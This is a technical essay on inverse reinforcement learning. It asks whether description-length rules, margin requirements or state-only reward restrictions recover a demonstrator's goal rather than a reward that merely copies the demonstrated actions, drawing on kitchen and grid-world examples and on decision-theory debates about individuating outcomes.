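Varied starting points favor the intended reward because they make a literal copy of the behavior longer. When dishes are scattered around the kitchen, the person passes through many more states. A table that lists an action for each of the 64 states in a fixed order takes 128 bits. If the intended reward still leaves 4 bits per round unexplained, the two rewards tie at round 23 instead of round 7. The table grows with the number of states, but a copying program that plans from the intended reward, as in the bound derived earlier, can stay much shorter.

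A reward that copies no behavior can also be shorter than the intended one. Suppose that 12 of the intended reward's 36 bits specify what to do with broken dishes, and no dish ever breaks. A reward without this clause predicts the recorded steps equally well and takes 24 + 4k bits. It is 12 bits shorter than the intended reward at every k, so the intended reward is never the shortest. The truncated reward is the shortest from the second round to the ninth, ties with the table at the tenth, and is longer than the table from the eleventh. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this limit in their grid world, where a learner cannot discover that a task forbids lava if the demonstrations take place where there is no lava. Some of the task descriptions they recovered also differed from the true one in what happened after a particular tile, because the layout and the 15-step horizon made the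 alternatives indistinguishable.

A teacher who chooses the demonstrations can reduce the problem. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that specifies the demonstrator's reward up to equivalence. They reduce this to the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every required item and has an efficient approximation. Demonstrations chosen this way would suit the two-part rule because they test more of the reward in fewer steps and repeat habits less often.

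### Results on misspecified models

Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that if one of the candidate models contains the true distribution, description-length methods typically end up choosing the smallest model that contains it. For rewards, this doesn't guarantee that they choose the intended one, because the log-policy reward always fits equally well. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards remain feasible no matter how many demonstrations the learner has.

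When all the models are wrong, the results can be much worse. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) constructed a classification problem in which a two-part code keeps selecting a poor classifier no matter how much data it receives. The construction needs infinitely many candidates. Grünwald and Roos report that with finitely many, the code eventually selects the best candidate, but it can select arbitrarily bad ones even when the sample is fairly large.

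With enough demonstrations, the copying reward becomes the shortest, which is a different kind of failure. For Grünwald and Roos, the best of several wrong models is the one closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the one that predicts best. In the kitchen example, that is the copying reward. The code correctly selects the best predictor of the person's steps, but the designer wanted the person's goal.

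Grünwald and Roos describe the standard remedy, which raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, so that the data count for less. In a two-part code, this multiplies the bits for the demonstrations by η. A fixed η delays the point at which copying becomes the shortest explanation but cannot prevent it. With η at one half, the totals in the kitchen become 1 + 8k for the constant reward, 36 + 2k for the intended reward and 64 for the copying reward. The learner behaves as if it had watched half as many rounds, so copying ties with the intended reward at round 14 instead of round 7.

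Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how far a demonstrator's policy may depart from the optimal, Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extend this to errors above a chosen threshold and again find reward inference highly sensitive to a slightly wrong model. Neither result relies on a preference for short rewards, so the concern about wrong rationality models stands without the two-part rule. The rule adds a specific prediction about which wrong reward the learner will choose and when.

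*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result. The learner chooses the transition probabilities under which the expert demonstrates, and is evaluated by how much value an agent loses in each environment by acting on the inferred reward. If the assumed model of the expert is wrong, for example in its value of β, the paper's guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. More demonstrations neither remove this error nor increase it.

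The two accounts measure a habit differently. In the kitchen, always crossing the room first delivers the dishes just as fast as any other route. Even by the entropy-regularized standard of Villin and colleagues, which also rewards randomness, this habit loses only (1/β) · log 2 at each tie, and the loss shrinks as β grows. In a two-part code, each tie takes a full bit to encode, however large β is. Villin and colleagues' learner is also less able to copy behavior, because it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features the designer has supplied. It can represent the copying table only if those features identify particular actions in particular states.

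Experiments in which more data helped have a similar restriction. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) tested a learner on tasks with points to visit in a certain order and threats to avoid. With 10 or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed only two complete demonstrations when the learner started with no knowledge of the task. The candidates included a task that accepts any behavior, yet the search settled on descriptions with the drying rule and a ban on lava. Part of the reason is that a demonstration of up to 15 steps, with four possible moves at each, can take up to 30 bits to record if the agent has no goal, so the constant reward loses its advantage quickly. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) uses a likelihood that makes a related comparison,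 between how often the demonstrator satisfies a task and how often random actions would, so a task that random actions always satisfy can't gain support from the demonstrator's success. None of this tests the late takeover, however. The task descriptions in the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues refer to the colors of the tiles the agent visits, so they can't single out one move on one square.

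## Requiring the demonstrated behavior to win by a margin

The shortest-optimal rule returns a constant reward however much behavior the learner records, because it accepts rewards under which the demonstrated action only ties with the others. The obvious reply is to reject ties. To explain why someone carried the cups to the dishwasher, a reward has to make carrying them better than leaving them on the table. A constant reward doesn't, so on this view it isn't an explanation, and its short description is irrelevant.

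Designers collect demonstrations because they believe the demonstrator was trying to achieve something. A reward that makes every outcome equally good contradicts that belief, which justifies requiring a margin. The two-part rule already penalizes ties with extra bits. A margin replaces this penalty with a requirement that the demonstrated behavior score better than its alternatives by some minimum amount, and the learner takes the shortest reward that meets this requirement.

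The minimum margin can't be arbitrarily small, because a reward of a billionth of a point for a clean table would also break the ties. Doubling a reward doubles every difference between actions, so a margin is only meaningful if rewards have a limited range or if large rewards carry a penalty.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

The idea is as old as the formal problem. To deal with the many rewards that fit a policy, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes picking one that "maximally differentiates the observed policy from other, sub-optimal policies". Let the gap in a state be the action value of the demonstrated action minus that of the next-best action, assuming that the agent follows the demonstrated policy afterwards. Ng and Russell's program is then:

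maximize (the sum of the gaps over all states) − λ · (the sum of |R| over all its entries)

subject to a gap of at least 0 in every state and |R| ≤ R_max everywhere

Once the policy is fixed, every value is a weighted sum of rewards, so this is a linear program that standard software solves exactly. Ng and Russell wrote it for rewards that depend only on the state, but it works the same way when rewards also depend on the action.

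Parr (2024) explains the parts of the program in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*. A reward of zero would satisfy the constraints on the gaps for any policy, so the program also maximizes the gaps. It bounds the rewards because the gaps could otherwise grow without limit. The λ term favors rewards that are zero in most places. Parr's version adds up the gaps between the demonstrated action and all the others, so a large lead over a terrible action counts even if the demonstrated action barely beats the runner-up. IISc's *Lecture 23* instead compares whole policies and maximizes the lead over the second-best policy from a given starting state.

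Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) still use this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. They observe that most existing methods solve a nonconvex problem, which is a drawback where robustness and reproducibility are critical. They adapt Ng and Russell's formulation to CVXPY, a language for stating convex problems.

As λ increases, the estimated reward becomes simpler, as The Gradient notes, and beyond a critical value it is zero everywhere. Doubling a reward doubles both the summed gap and the penalty, so the sign of the objective depends only on whether the ratio of the summed gap to the total size of the reward exceeds λ. The critical value is λ₀, the largest ratio that any reward can reach within the constraints. If λ is below λ₀, some nonzero reward has a positive score, and the program returns one that separates the demonstrated behavior from its alternatives.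 If λ is above λ₀, every nonzero reward has a negative score, so the program returns the zero reward, which is constant.

### Margins that grow with disagreement

When a learner adds up gaps, a large lead in one state can make up for a tie in another. Maximum margin planning avoids this by comparing the demonstration with every other policy. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn a mapping from features of the environment to costs, so that the best plan under those costs mimics the expert. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, describe the condition as making the teacher's example cheaper than any other policy by a margin scaled by a loss. With rewards in place of costs, this becomes:

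total reward of the demonstrated policy ≥ total reward of π′ + loss(π′), for every other policy π′

The loss measures how far π′ departs from the demonstration, in a simple version by counting the steps on which π′ takes a different action. A route that differs from the driver's at one corner then has to score only slightly worse, while a route through another part of town has to score much worse. With a fixed margin, the required lead over both routes would be the same. Constant rewards fail the condition because they give all policies the same total, while any policy that departs from the demonstration has a positive loss and so must score lower.

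Economists dealt with a similar problem decades earlier. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, concerns a shopper's recorded purchases at various prices. Any record is consistent with a shopper who is indifferent between everything, so the theorem requires nonsatiation, meaning that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another the shopper would prefer. This condition rules out a constant utility function, and some records then fit no utility function. For example, a shopper might buy A when B is cheaper, and later buy B when A is cheaper.

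Nonsatiation doesn't set a minimum lead, but it also excludes the closest equivalent of a behavior-copying reward, which is a utility of 1 for every bundle the shopper bought and 0 for every other bundle. This utility violates the condition because no bundle near a purchase is better than the purchase. But the condition has no direct counterpart for a robot with a finite list of states and actions, because there is nothing like "slightly more" of an action.

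### Newer ways to exclude constant rewards

Econometric models of choices over time now usually add random shocks to preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard form of these shocks gives the same choice probabilities as an entropy bonus in inverse reinforcement learning. Orderly behavior is therefore evidence against a constant reward in both fields.

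The regularized planners of Jeon and colleagues exclude constant rewards for the same reason. An ordinary margin sets only a minimum gap in value between two actions, but an entropy bonus fixes the gap at exactly 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the person who carries a cup 98 percent of the time, with β at 5, the gap is about 0.78. Every reward that fits the policy has this gap, including the intended reward and the log-policy reward described earlier, so a preference for larger gaps can't decide between them.

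The experiments by Jeon and colleagues don't separate the two rewards either. In one, the expert chose among four actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For the entropy bonus with β = 1, they checked the learned reward against a "ground truth" that was the log-policy reward itself, with values from −2.30 to −0.92. The learner recovered this reward, so it found a copying reward.

In another experiment, an expert could move in eight directions on a plane with three target positions. Jeon and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, trained new agents on it, and measured how far the agents' action probabilities diverged from the expert's. The best results were comparable to behavioral cloning, which imitates actions without inferring a reward. They also trained agents on four simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations for each. The agents matched the expert's score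 on three of the robots while the reward and the policy were being learned together, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did not closely match the expert's behavior. A perfect copying reward would get the best possible result on these divergence measures, so a good result is not evidence that the learner found the expert's goal.

Other researchers first describe the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the expert's behavior is optimal or nearly so, and then choose a reward from it. This avoids assuming a particular form of randomness. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, estimate this set from recorded trajectories. Because the set always contains the zero reward, they avoid choosing it by maximizing how much the expert outscores a deliberately poor policy,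 such as one that acts uniformly at random. If people have compared pairs of trajectories, they can also require the preferred one to score at least δ higher, which removes every reward that gives both the same score.

The tests used randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, trajectories of 20 steps, and 200 experiments for each sample size. The error measured how differently an optimal agent would behave under the learned reward and the true one. The linear programs generally had smaller errors than a maximum-likelihood method, and a tighter tolerance for suboptimal experts and added human comparisons both helped. However, the true reward in these tests was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second in every state. The first action is always optimal under that reward, so the true reward was itself a copying reward, and a method that could return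 only copying rewards would have passed.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the approach to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far from optimal it is, and a reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within its limit under that reward. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, but a constant reward always remains in it. Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The learner can require a positive gap for actions that no demonstrator took, use known differences in performance between demonstrators, or maximize the demonstrators' average lead over a poor baseline policy.

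Kim and colleagues ran one test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. They then measured how far a policy that knew all the portals fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum-entropy method's shortfall only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The trained model preferred the optimal answer to one with at most one error in 70.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 32.3 percent for the maximum-entropy method. A constant reward would have reached 50 percent.

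This is better evidence than a test with a single expert. No demonstrator knew every portal, so copying one of them or copying their most common action would not have been enough. The maximum-entropy method failed because it fitted the pooled behavior. The grid measure still can't distinguish a goal from a copy of a better policy, since a reward for copying each action of the policy that knows all the portals would get a perfect score of zero.

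### Why copying has the largest worst-state margin

To see whether a margin excludes copying, suppose that the learner knows the complete policy and that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let the copying reward be 1 for the demonstrated action and −1 for every other action. As with the earlier version of this reward, every state has the same value, so the gap between the demonstrated action and any other is just the difference in immediate reward, which is 2 in every state.

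No reward in this range has a larger gap in its worst state. The proof does not come from a published source, but it needs only the definitions:

1. Take any reward between −1 and 1, and let x be the state in which the demonstrated policy has its lowest value, V(x).
2. Any other action in x earns at least −1 now, and the next states are worth at least V(x) on average. Its action value is therefore at least −1 + γV(x).
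3. The gap in x is then at most V(x) − (−1 + γV(x)), which equals (1 − γ)V(x) + 1.
4. Since no reward exceeds 1, V(x) is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the gap is at most 2.

Only the copying reward reaches this limit. A gap of 2 in x requires V(x) to be 1/(1 − γ). Since x has the lowest value, every other state must have that value too, so the demonstrated action must earn 1 everywhere. The gap to any other action is then 1 minus that action's reward, which is 2 only if the reward is −1. A learner that maximizes the smallest gap will therefore return the copying reward, whatever the demonstrator's goal is and however the world works.

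The copying reward also satisfies a margin that counts disagreements. Under this reward, a policy loses 2 points each time it departs from the demonstration, with later departures discounted. If the margin also increases by 2 for each departure, discounted the same way, the copying reward meets the condition of maximum margin planning with equality for every alternative policy.

No other reward between −1 and 1 can meet that condition from every starting state. Any policy falls short of the demonstrated one by the discounted sum of the gaps at the steps where it departs. A policy that departs once and then returns to the demonstrated behavior loses exactly one gap, so each gap must be at least 2. If the designer requires a smaller margin, such as half a point per disagreement, other rewards may also meet the condition. The copying reward still exceeds the required margin by the most when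 each reward is judged by its worst state. However, like other feature-based learners, the method of Ratliff and colleagues can express a copying reward only if the features allow it.

A margin can make matters worse when description length decides among the rewards that pass. The newspaper carrier's copying reward, "turn right", meets the largest possible worst-state margin and takes one line of code. In the kitchen, stepping across and stepping along tie under the intended reward at four of the eight steps, so requiring a positive margin at every demonstrated step excludes both the intended reward and the constant one, and leaves the copying table. A bonus for the person's habit would break the ties, as before, but it would have to be large to meet a sizable margin, and the reward would then be partly a reward for copying.

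### When a margin favors the goal

An invented example with two states shows that summed gaps can favor the goal over copying. In the good state, the demonstrator can stay or leave for the bad state, and both actions available in the bad state lead back to it. The demonstrator stays in the good state, and γ is 0.9.

Let the goal reward be 1 for every step that ends in the good state and −1 for every step that ends in the bad one. In the good state, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth −10, a gap of 20. In the bad state the actions tie, so the gaps sum to 20. The copying reward has a gap of 2 in each state, which sums to 4. No other reward between −1 and 1 reaches a sum of 20 in this example, so Ng and Russell's program returns the goal reward if λ is small. A learner that ranks rewards by their smallest gap chooses the copying reward, because its smallest gap is 2 and the goal reward's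 is 0.

This contrast depends on the learner having information about what the demonstrator would do in the bad state. If the recordings cover only the good state, a copying reward that gives −1 to everything unrecorded is the same function as the goal reward, so it has the same summed gap.

The two-cup example gives the opposite result. If the goal reward is 1 for each step that begins with a clean table and −1 for every other step, the gap between carrying and waiting is 1.62 with two cups left and 1.8 with one. With no cups left, trying to carry one does nothing, so the actions tie. The gaps sum to 3.42 for the goal reward and 6 for the copying reward.

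The proof above explains the difference. Its second and third steps apply in any state, not just the worst one, as long as the wrong action leads to states worth at least as much as the present one, so the gap in any such state can't exceed 2. In the two-cup example, the alternative to the demonstrated action always leaves the table as it was, so the copying reward has the largest summed gap of any reward in the range. A goal reward can only do better if some wrong action makes the situation worse, as leaving the good state does.

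A lead over random behavior similarly depends on the consequences of mistakes. The table gives the results for rewards between −1 and 1. In one example, the demonstrator and the random agent both start in the good state, and in the other, they both start with two cups on the table.

| Margin | Good and bad state: goal | Good and bad state: copying | Two cups: goal | Two cups: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
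| Sum of the gaps | 20 | 4 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Smallest gap | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lead over a random policy | 18.2 | 10 | 2.8 | 10 |

In the two-cup example, the demonstrator takes each demonstrated action more often than the random agent does, and every other action less often. A learner that maximizes the demonstrator's lead over the random agent therefore assigns a reward of 1 to each demonstrated action and −1 to every other action, which is the copying reward. A worst-state margin, or one that counts disagreements, favors the copying reward in every world. A summed gap or a lead over a random policy can favor the goal reward when mistakes do lasting damage, but both favor the copying reward in the two-cup example, where a mistake only wastes time.

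Ng and Russell's penalty on the size of the reward can change this result. In the two-cup example with R_max equal to 1, their linear program returns the copying reward if λ is below 0.1. If λ is between 1 and 2.71, it returns a reward of 1 for waiting at a clean table and 0 for everything else, which is almost what the designer wanted. The penalty disfavors the copying reward because that reward has a nonzero entry for every action in every state. Description length doesn't penalize having so many nonzero entries if a short program can fill them all in.

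The useful range of λ depends on the world. The critical value is 2.71 for the two cups but 10 for the good and bad states, so a λ of 5 gives a sensible reward in one case and a reward of zero in the other.

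## Restricting what the reward may depend on

Several kinds of margin exclude constant rewards but favor the copying reward. A copying reward has to depend on the demonstrator's actions, so a designer can exclude it by not letting the reward depend on them.

A principled argument for this restriction is that a goal concerns how the world turns out, and actions matter only through their effects. The person in the kitchen wanted a clean table and would have been just as satisfied if a friend had carried the cups. On this view, a reward for the actions themselves merely describes the behavior again. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, similarly argues that rewards on the state of the environment model goal-directed behavior better than rewards that can also depend on the agent's history.

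The restriction also makes the hypothesis that an agent has a goal falsifiable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if rewards may depend on actions, a designer can pick any non-empty set of actions in each state and find a reward that makes exactly those actions optimal. The proof uses a version of the copying reward. Every policy that picks one action per state is therefore the best policy for some reward, so calling an agent a reward maximizer doesn't rule out any of these policies.

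### State-only rewards

A state-only reward R(s) gives a number to each state, whatever the agent does there. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show that, because R(s) is the same for every action, comparing actions depends only on the next states.

In the two-cup example with rewards between −1 and 1, Ng and Russell's linear program returned the copying reward when rewards could depend on actions and the penalty λ was small. With state-only rewards it does much better. Let R₀, R₁ and R₂ be the rewards with zero, one and two cups left on the table. The gaps between carrying and waiting then add up to

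0.9 × (1.9·R₀ − 0.9·R₁ − R₂)

This sum is largest when R₀ is 1 and the other two are −1. These values reward a clean table. If λ is between 0.9 and 1.71, the program returns 1 for a clean table and 0 otherwise, which is the intended reward. If λ is above 1.71, it returns 0 everywhere.

Even with state-only rewards, the learner should require a margin only between actions that have different effects. At a clean table, carrying and waiting have the same effect, so they tie under every state-only reward. A learner that required a positive margin in every state would therefore reject all state-only rewards, including the intended one.

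If the reward can depend only on the state, it can no longer be the log-policy reward, which could reproduce any action probabilities of a noisily rational demonstrator. In a world with three states and two actions, a policy is set by three independent probabilities. A state-only reward has only two independent values, because adding the same constant to all three rewards doesn't change the policy. Most noisy policies therefore don't exactly match any state-only reward.

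### A demonstrator who always moves

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The demonstrator always moves. A copying reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying explains this perfectly.

No state-only reward does, unless it is constant. Suppose that A has the higher reward. For someone who always moves, being in A is worth more than being in B by

V(A) − V(B) = (R(A) − R(B)) / (1 + γ)

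because such a person collects the same two rewards in alternation and in A gets the better one first. In A, staying for one step before moving again is better than moving at once, by γ times this difference. With γ at 0.9 and rewards that differ by 1, the advantage is about 0.47. Moving is therefore not optimal in A, and the same argument applies to B if B has the higher reward. If one state were better, the demonstrator should have stayed in it.

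This leaves only the constant reward. Restricting what a reward may depend on cannot exclude it, because a constant depends on nothing. The restriction therefore needs to be combined with a margin or a likelihood.

In the two-state world, a margin then excludes every candidate, and the learner can report that no goal about these states explains the behavior. With a likelihood, the learner instead settles on a constant reward, which treats perfectly regular behavior as random. Under a constant reward, a Boltzmann planner moves half the time, so each round trip from A to B and back takes 2 bits to record. No state-only reward needs fewer. If A is worth 1 more than B and β is 5, for example, the planner is most likely to stay in A, and a round trip takes about 6.5 bits.

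### Rewards built from features

Designers often restrict the reward further, to a short list of measurements. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature φ has a value between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For driving, a feature might indicate whether the car has just collided with another or whether it is in the middle lane. The learner must find a policy that does as well as the expert under the unknown weights.

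Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. It searches for a policy whose feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average, are close to the expert's. A policy's value is the weighted sum of its feature expectations, so if two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε under every permitted set of weights. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose between rewards, as long as they only want good behavior in the world of the demonstrations.

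Features exclude a copying reward only if the designer leaves actions out of them. Abbeel and Ng mostly left them out, but remarked that features of actions pose "no additional difficulties" for their algorithms. *Goal completion*, a post that builds on their work, adds actions to the features and describes this as a minor modification. The change is minor for the computation, but if there is a feature for every pair of state and action, the weighted sums of the features include every copying reward, up to scale.

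### Instrumental reward functions

Kosoy's restriction applies to agents that can't see everything they care about. Kosoy gives the example of a donor in Dominica who pays to protect someone in Africa from malaria and may never see the result. A reward that depends on hidden states would cover this case, but a designer could then give different rewards to two states that no observation can distinguish. An agent might have to choose between two actions, only one of which leads to the good state, with no way to learn which.

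To prevent this, Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences. An instrumental state gives the probability of every future observation after any sequence of actions and observations. If two states agree on all these probabilities, they are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function then gives each instrumental state a number, subject to two conditions:

- It is continuous, so states that make nearly the same predictions have nearly the same reward.
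- It is affine, so a state equivalent to a coin flip between two others has the average of their rewards.

Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to one based on experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for what the agent has observed by then. A state's reward is the average score the experiment would produce if it started there. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. Opening a shutter would show whether it does, but would also make machinery inside the box ruin any paperclips. Opening the shutter is the experiment that defines the reward, even though the agent should seldom do it.

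Kosoy contrasts these with semi-instrumental rewards, which may also depend on the history of actions and observations. One can easily construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes any given policy optimal under any given prior over environments, so without further assumptions these rewards can't be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behavior. Kosoy says only that being optimal for an instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition". The two-state world supports this. If the agent observes which state it is in, an instrumental reward amounts to one number for A and one for B, and always moving is optimal only if the two numbers are equal.

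### How copying returns through the state

How much the restriction rules out depends on what the description of the state includes. If the designer adds the previous state to the present one, the reward can depend on whether the state has changed. In the two-state world, a reward for change is the copying reward delayed by one step. It pays 1 after every move and 0 after every stay, so always moving is the only optimal policy.

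Letting the reward depend on the time has a similar effect. Suppose the demonstrator starts in A at time 0. A reward for being in A at even times and in B at odd times makes the recorded schedule optimal. This reward copies the path instead of the rule, so if an accident holds the person in place for one step, the best response is to stay for one more step and get back on schedule. Under "differs from last time", the best response would be to move at once. The robot arm mentioned by Abbeel and Ng is a similar case, since a penalty for deviating from a recorded trajectory depends on the arm's position and the time, but not on the motor commands.

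Posture and motion can reveal actions too. A household robot needs to track its arm's position and velocity, since both affect what happens next. When the robot pushes left, its arm moves left a moment later, so a reward for leftward motion is also a reward for pushing left.

A reward can copy some behavior even if it can't depend on the time or on past states. A reward of 1 for every state the demonstrator visited and 0 for every other state makes the recorded path optimal. In the kitchen example, this reward imitates the person badly, because pacing between two marked squares scores as well as completing the trip. At six of the eight steps, turning back scores as well as going on. If the path has an end, rewards that increase along it remove these ties, provided there are no shortcuts.

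The learner in the kitchen can also keep the intended reward and add a tiny bonus at just two states, the corners where the person turns on the way out and on the way back. Of all the shortest routes, only the habitual ones pass through those corners, so the bonuses break every tie correctly. Specifying each corner takes 6 bits. The amended reward takes 48 bits, ties with the intended reward at the third round and is shorter from the fourth. It still mostly rewards delivering dishes, so this is a mild form of copying. If the reward can depend on the previous state, however, it can again encode the whole copying table at the same length as before, 64 bits. Each of the table's eight entries names a previous state (6 bits) and the direction in which the person left it (2 bits), which together determine the present state.

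Letting the reward depend on history also has legitimate uses. For a night guard who walks back and forth between two gates, "differs from last time" describes the goal fairly well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of an agent that should always go in the same direction, no matter which. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this task, because if always going north and always going south are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. A reward that also depends on the previous direction can express it easily. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that standard rewards, which ignore history, cannot express some tasks. It also gives efficient procedures that find a standard reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

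Kosoy's definition blocks some of these routes. If a programmer adds a variable for the previous state and no future observation depends on it, the variable doesn't affect the instrumental state, so an instrumental reward can't use it. But past events often leave traces. With a clock and a camera that stores its recordings, an experiment could consist of reading the clock, replaying the last minute and scoring whether the person followed the schedule, so copying rewards of this sort are instrumental.

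### When the next state reveals the action

A reward on pairs of consecutive states can copy an action only if the action affects the next state. In the two-state world, staying and moving lead to different states, so the next state identifies the action with certainty. But if two buttons have the same effect, no reward on states can distinguish between them.

Copying the demonstrated action can still be the best policy when actions sometimes fail. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, an action fails 30 percent of the time and moves the agent in a random direction. If all four directions are equally likely, the agent reaches the intended cell 77.5 percent of the time and each of the other neighboring cells 7.5 percent of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving where the demonstrated action points therefore averages 0.775 for that action and 0.075 for any other.

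A reward that depends only on the current and next states can make the demonstrated action strictly best everywhere if and only if, in every state, no random mixture of the other actions gives the same next-state probabilities. If some mixture does, the demonstrated action's value is a weighted average of the other actions' values, so at least one of them is as good. Otherwise, the next states can be scored so that the demonstrated action has the highest expected score. Adjusting the scores so that this expected score is 1 in every state then removes any reason to sacrifice reward now for reward later.

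This condition can also exclude a genuine explanation. Suppose that scrubbing a pan lightly cleans it 20 percent of the time, scrubbing it moderately 50 percent and scrubbing it hard 80 percent. Flipping a coin to choose between light and hard scrubbing also cleans it 50 percent of the time, so no reward that depends only on the state of the pan can make moderate scrubbing the only best choice. A reward that also depends on effort can do so. If a clean pan is worth 10 and the effort of light, moderate and hard scrubbing subtracts 0, 1 and 5, the expected rewards are 2, 4 and 3.

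### Goals that concern actions

Effort is the most common reward that a strict state-only rule excludes. Abbeel and Ng's examples of simple rewards behind complicated behavior include the principles that limbs minimize jerk and that arms minimize changes in torque, the turning force at the joints. Both principles concern how the arm moves toward the target, so a learner that could reward only the arm's position could not use either. Yet they are among the best evidence that rewards can be short.

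Promises raise a different problem. Someone who has promised to wash up tonight may do it even though a roommate would otherwise have left the kitchen just as clean. A designer can account for this by adding "the promise was kept" to the state. But the state could equally include whether the person did as demonstrated, and the restriction by itself gives no reason to allow only the promise.

Rules of conduct have the same structure. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but when offered both apples, politely takes the small one. A learner that sees only which dessert the guest ends up with would infer that the guest ranks the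 big apple above the orange, the orange above the small apple, and the small apple above the big one, a circular ranking that no assignment of numbers to the three desserts can fit.

Kosoy's definition also seems to exclude some goals that concern the state of the world. An instrumental reward depends on what the agent could go on to observe, so it doesn't seem to allow for an agent that destroys itself to achieve something, such as a bodyguard robot that dies to save the person it protects.

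### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about preferences. Many decision theorists hold that no preference is irrational by itself and rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. They call this view moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that the view is unstable. In his example, a man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly.

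These preferences go in a circle, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Maurice can defend himself by counting staying at home as two outcomes, a pleasant one after turning down Rome and a cowardly one after turning down the mountains. With four outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking.

But anyone can make this defense. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb distinguishes "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are no longer circular either. If we allow every such distinction, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences. Kosoy's semi-instrumental rewards have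 the same defect, because a description detailed enough to include the history can make any policy optimal.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only when the difference could give a rational person a reason to prefer one of them. Another version keeps the outcomes separate but requires people to be indifferent between them when the difference could not give such a reason. Broome treats the two versions as essentially the same condition, but the second is more practical for a robot because its world model may need the time and the position of the arm to predict what happens next. The designer can leave both in the state and require states that differ only in time and arm position to have the same reward. This rules out the reward for following a schedule without making the robot's predictions worse.

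Someone still has to decide which differences justify a preference. Filipović changes Maurice's story to show how quickly this becomes difficult. Maurice now wants to avoid staying at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. It isn't clear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason, or why it would be if Herb's dislike of certain pairings is not. The same kind of question arises for a household robot when a person always walks around a rug. The person may have the sensible goal of sparing the rug or just a habit of avoiding that part of the floor, and the robot would see the same path in either case.

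Two replies are meant to avoid judging preferences from outside. Dreier (1996) asks whether Maurice also has the hypothetical preferences that his defense implies. For example, he should prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering, even though he never faces that choice. Filipović answers that Herb could have matching hypothetical preferences too, and they would not make his circle any more sensible. The test is also of little use to a learner with only demonstrations, because nobody can demonstrate a choice that cannot occur.

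Mamou replies that decision theory already assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent. On this view, a separate theory of representation is needed to determine whether a description is legitimate. That may defend the consistency requirements, but it would make inverse reinforcement learning circular, because describing the state correctly would require already knowing what the demonstrator cares about, which is what the learner is meant to infer.

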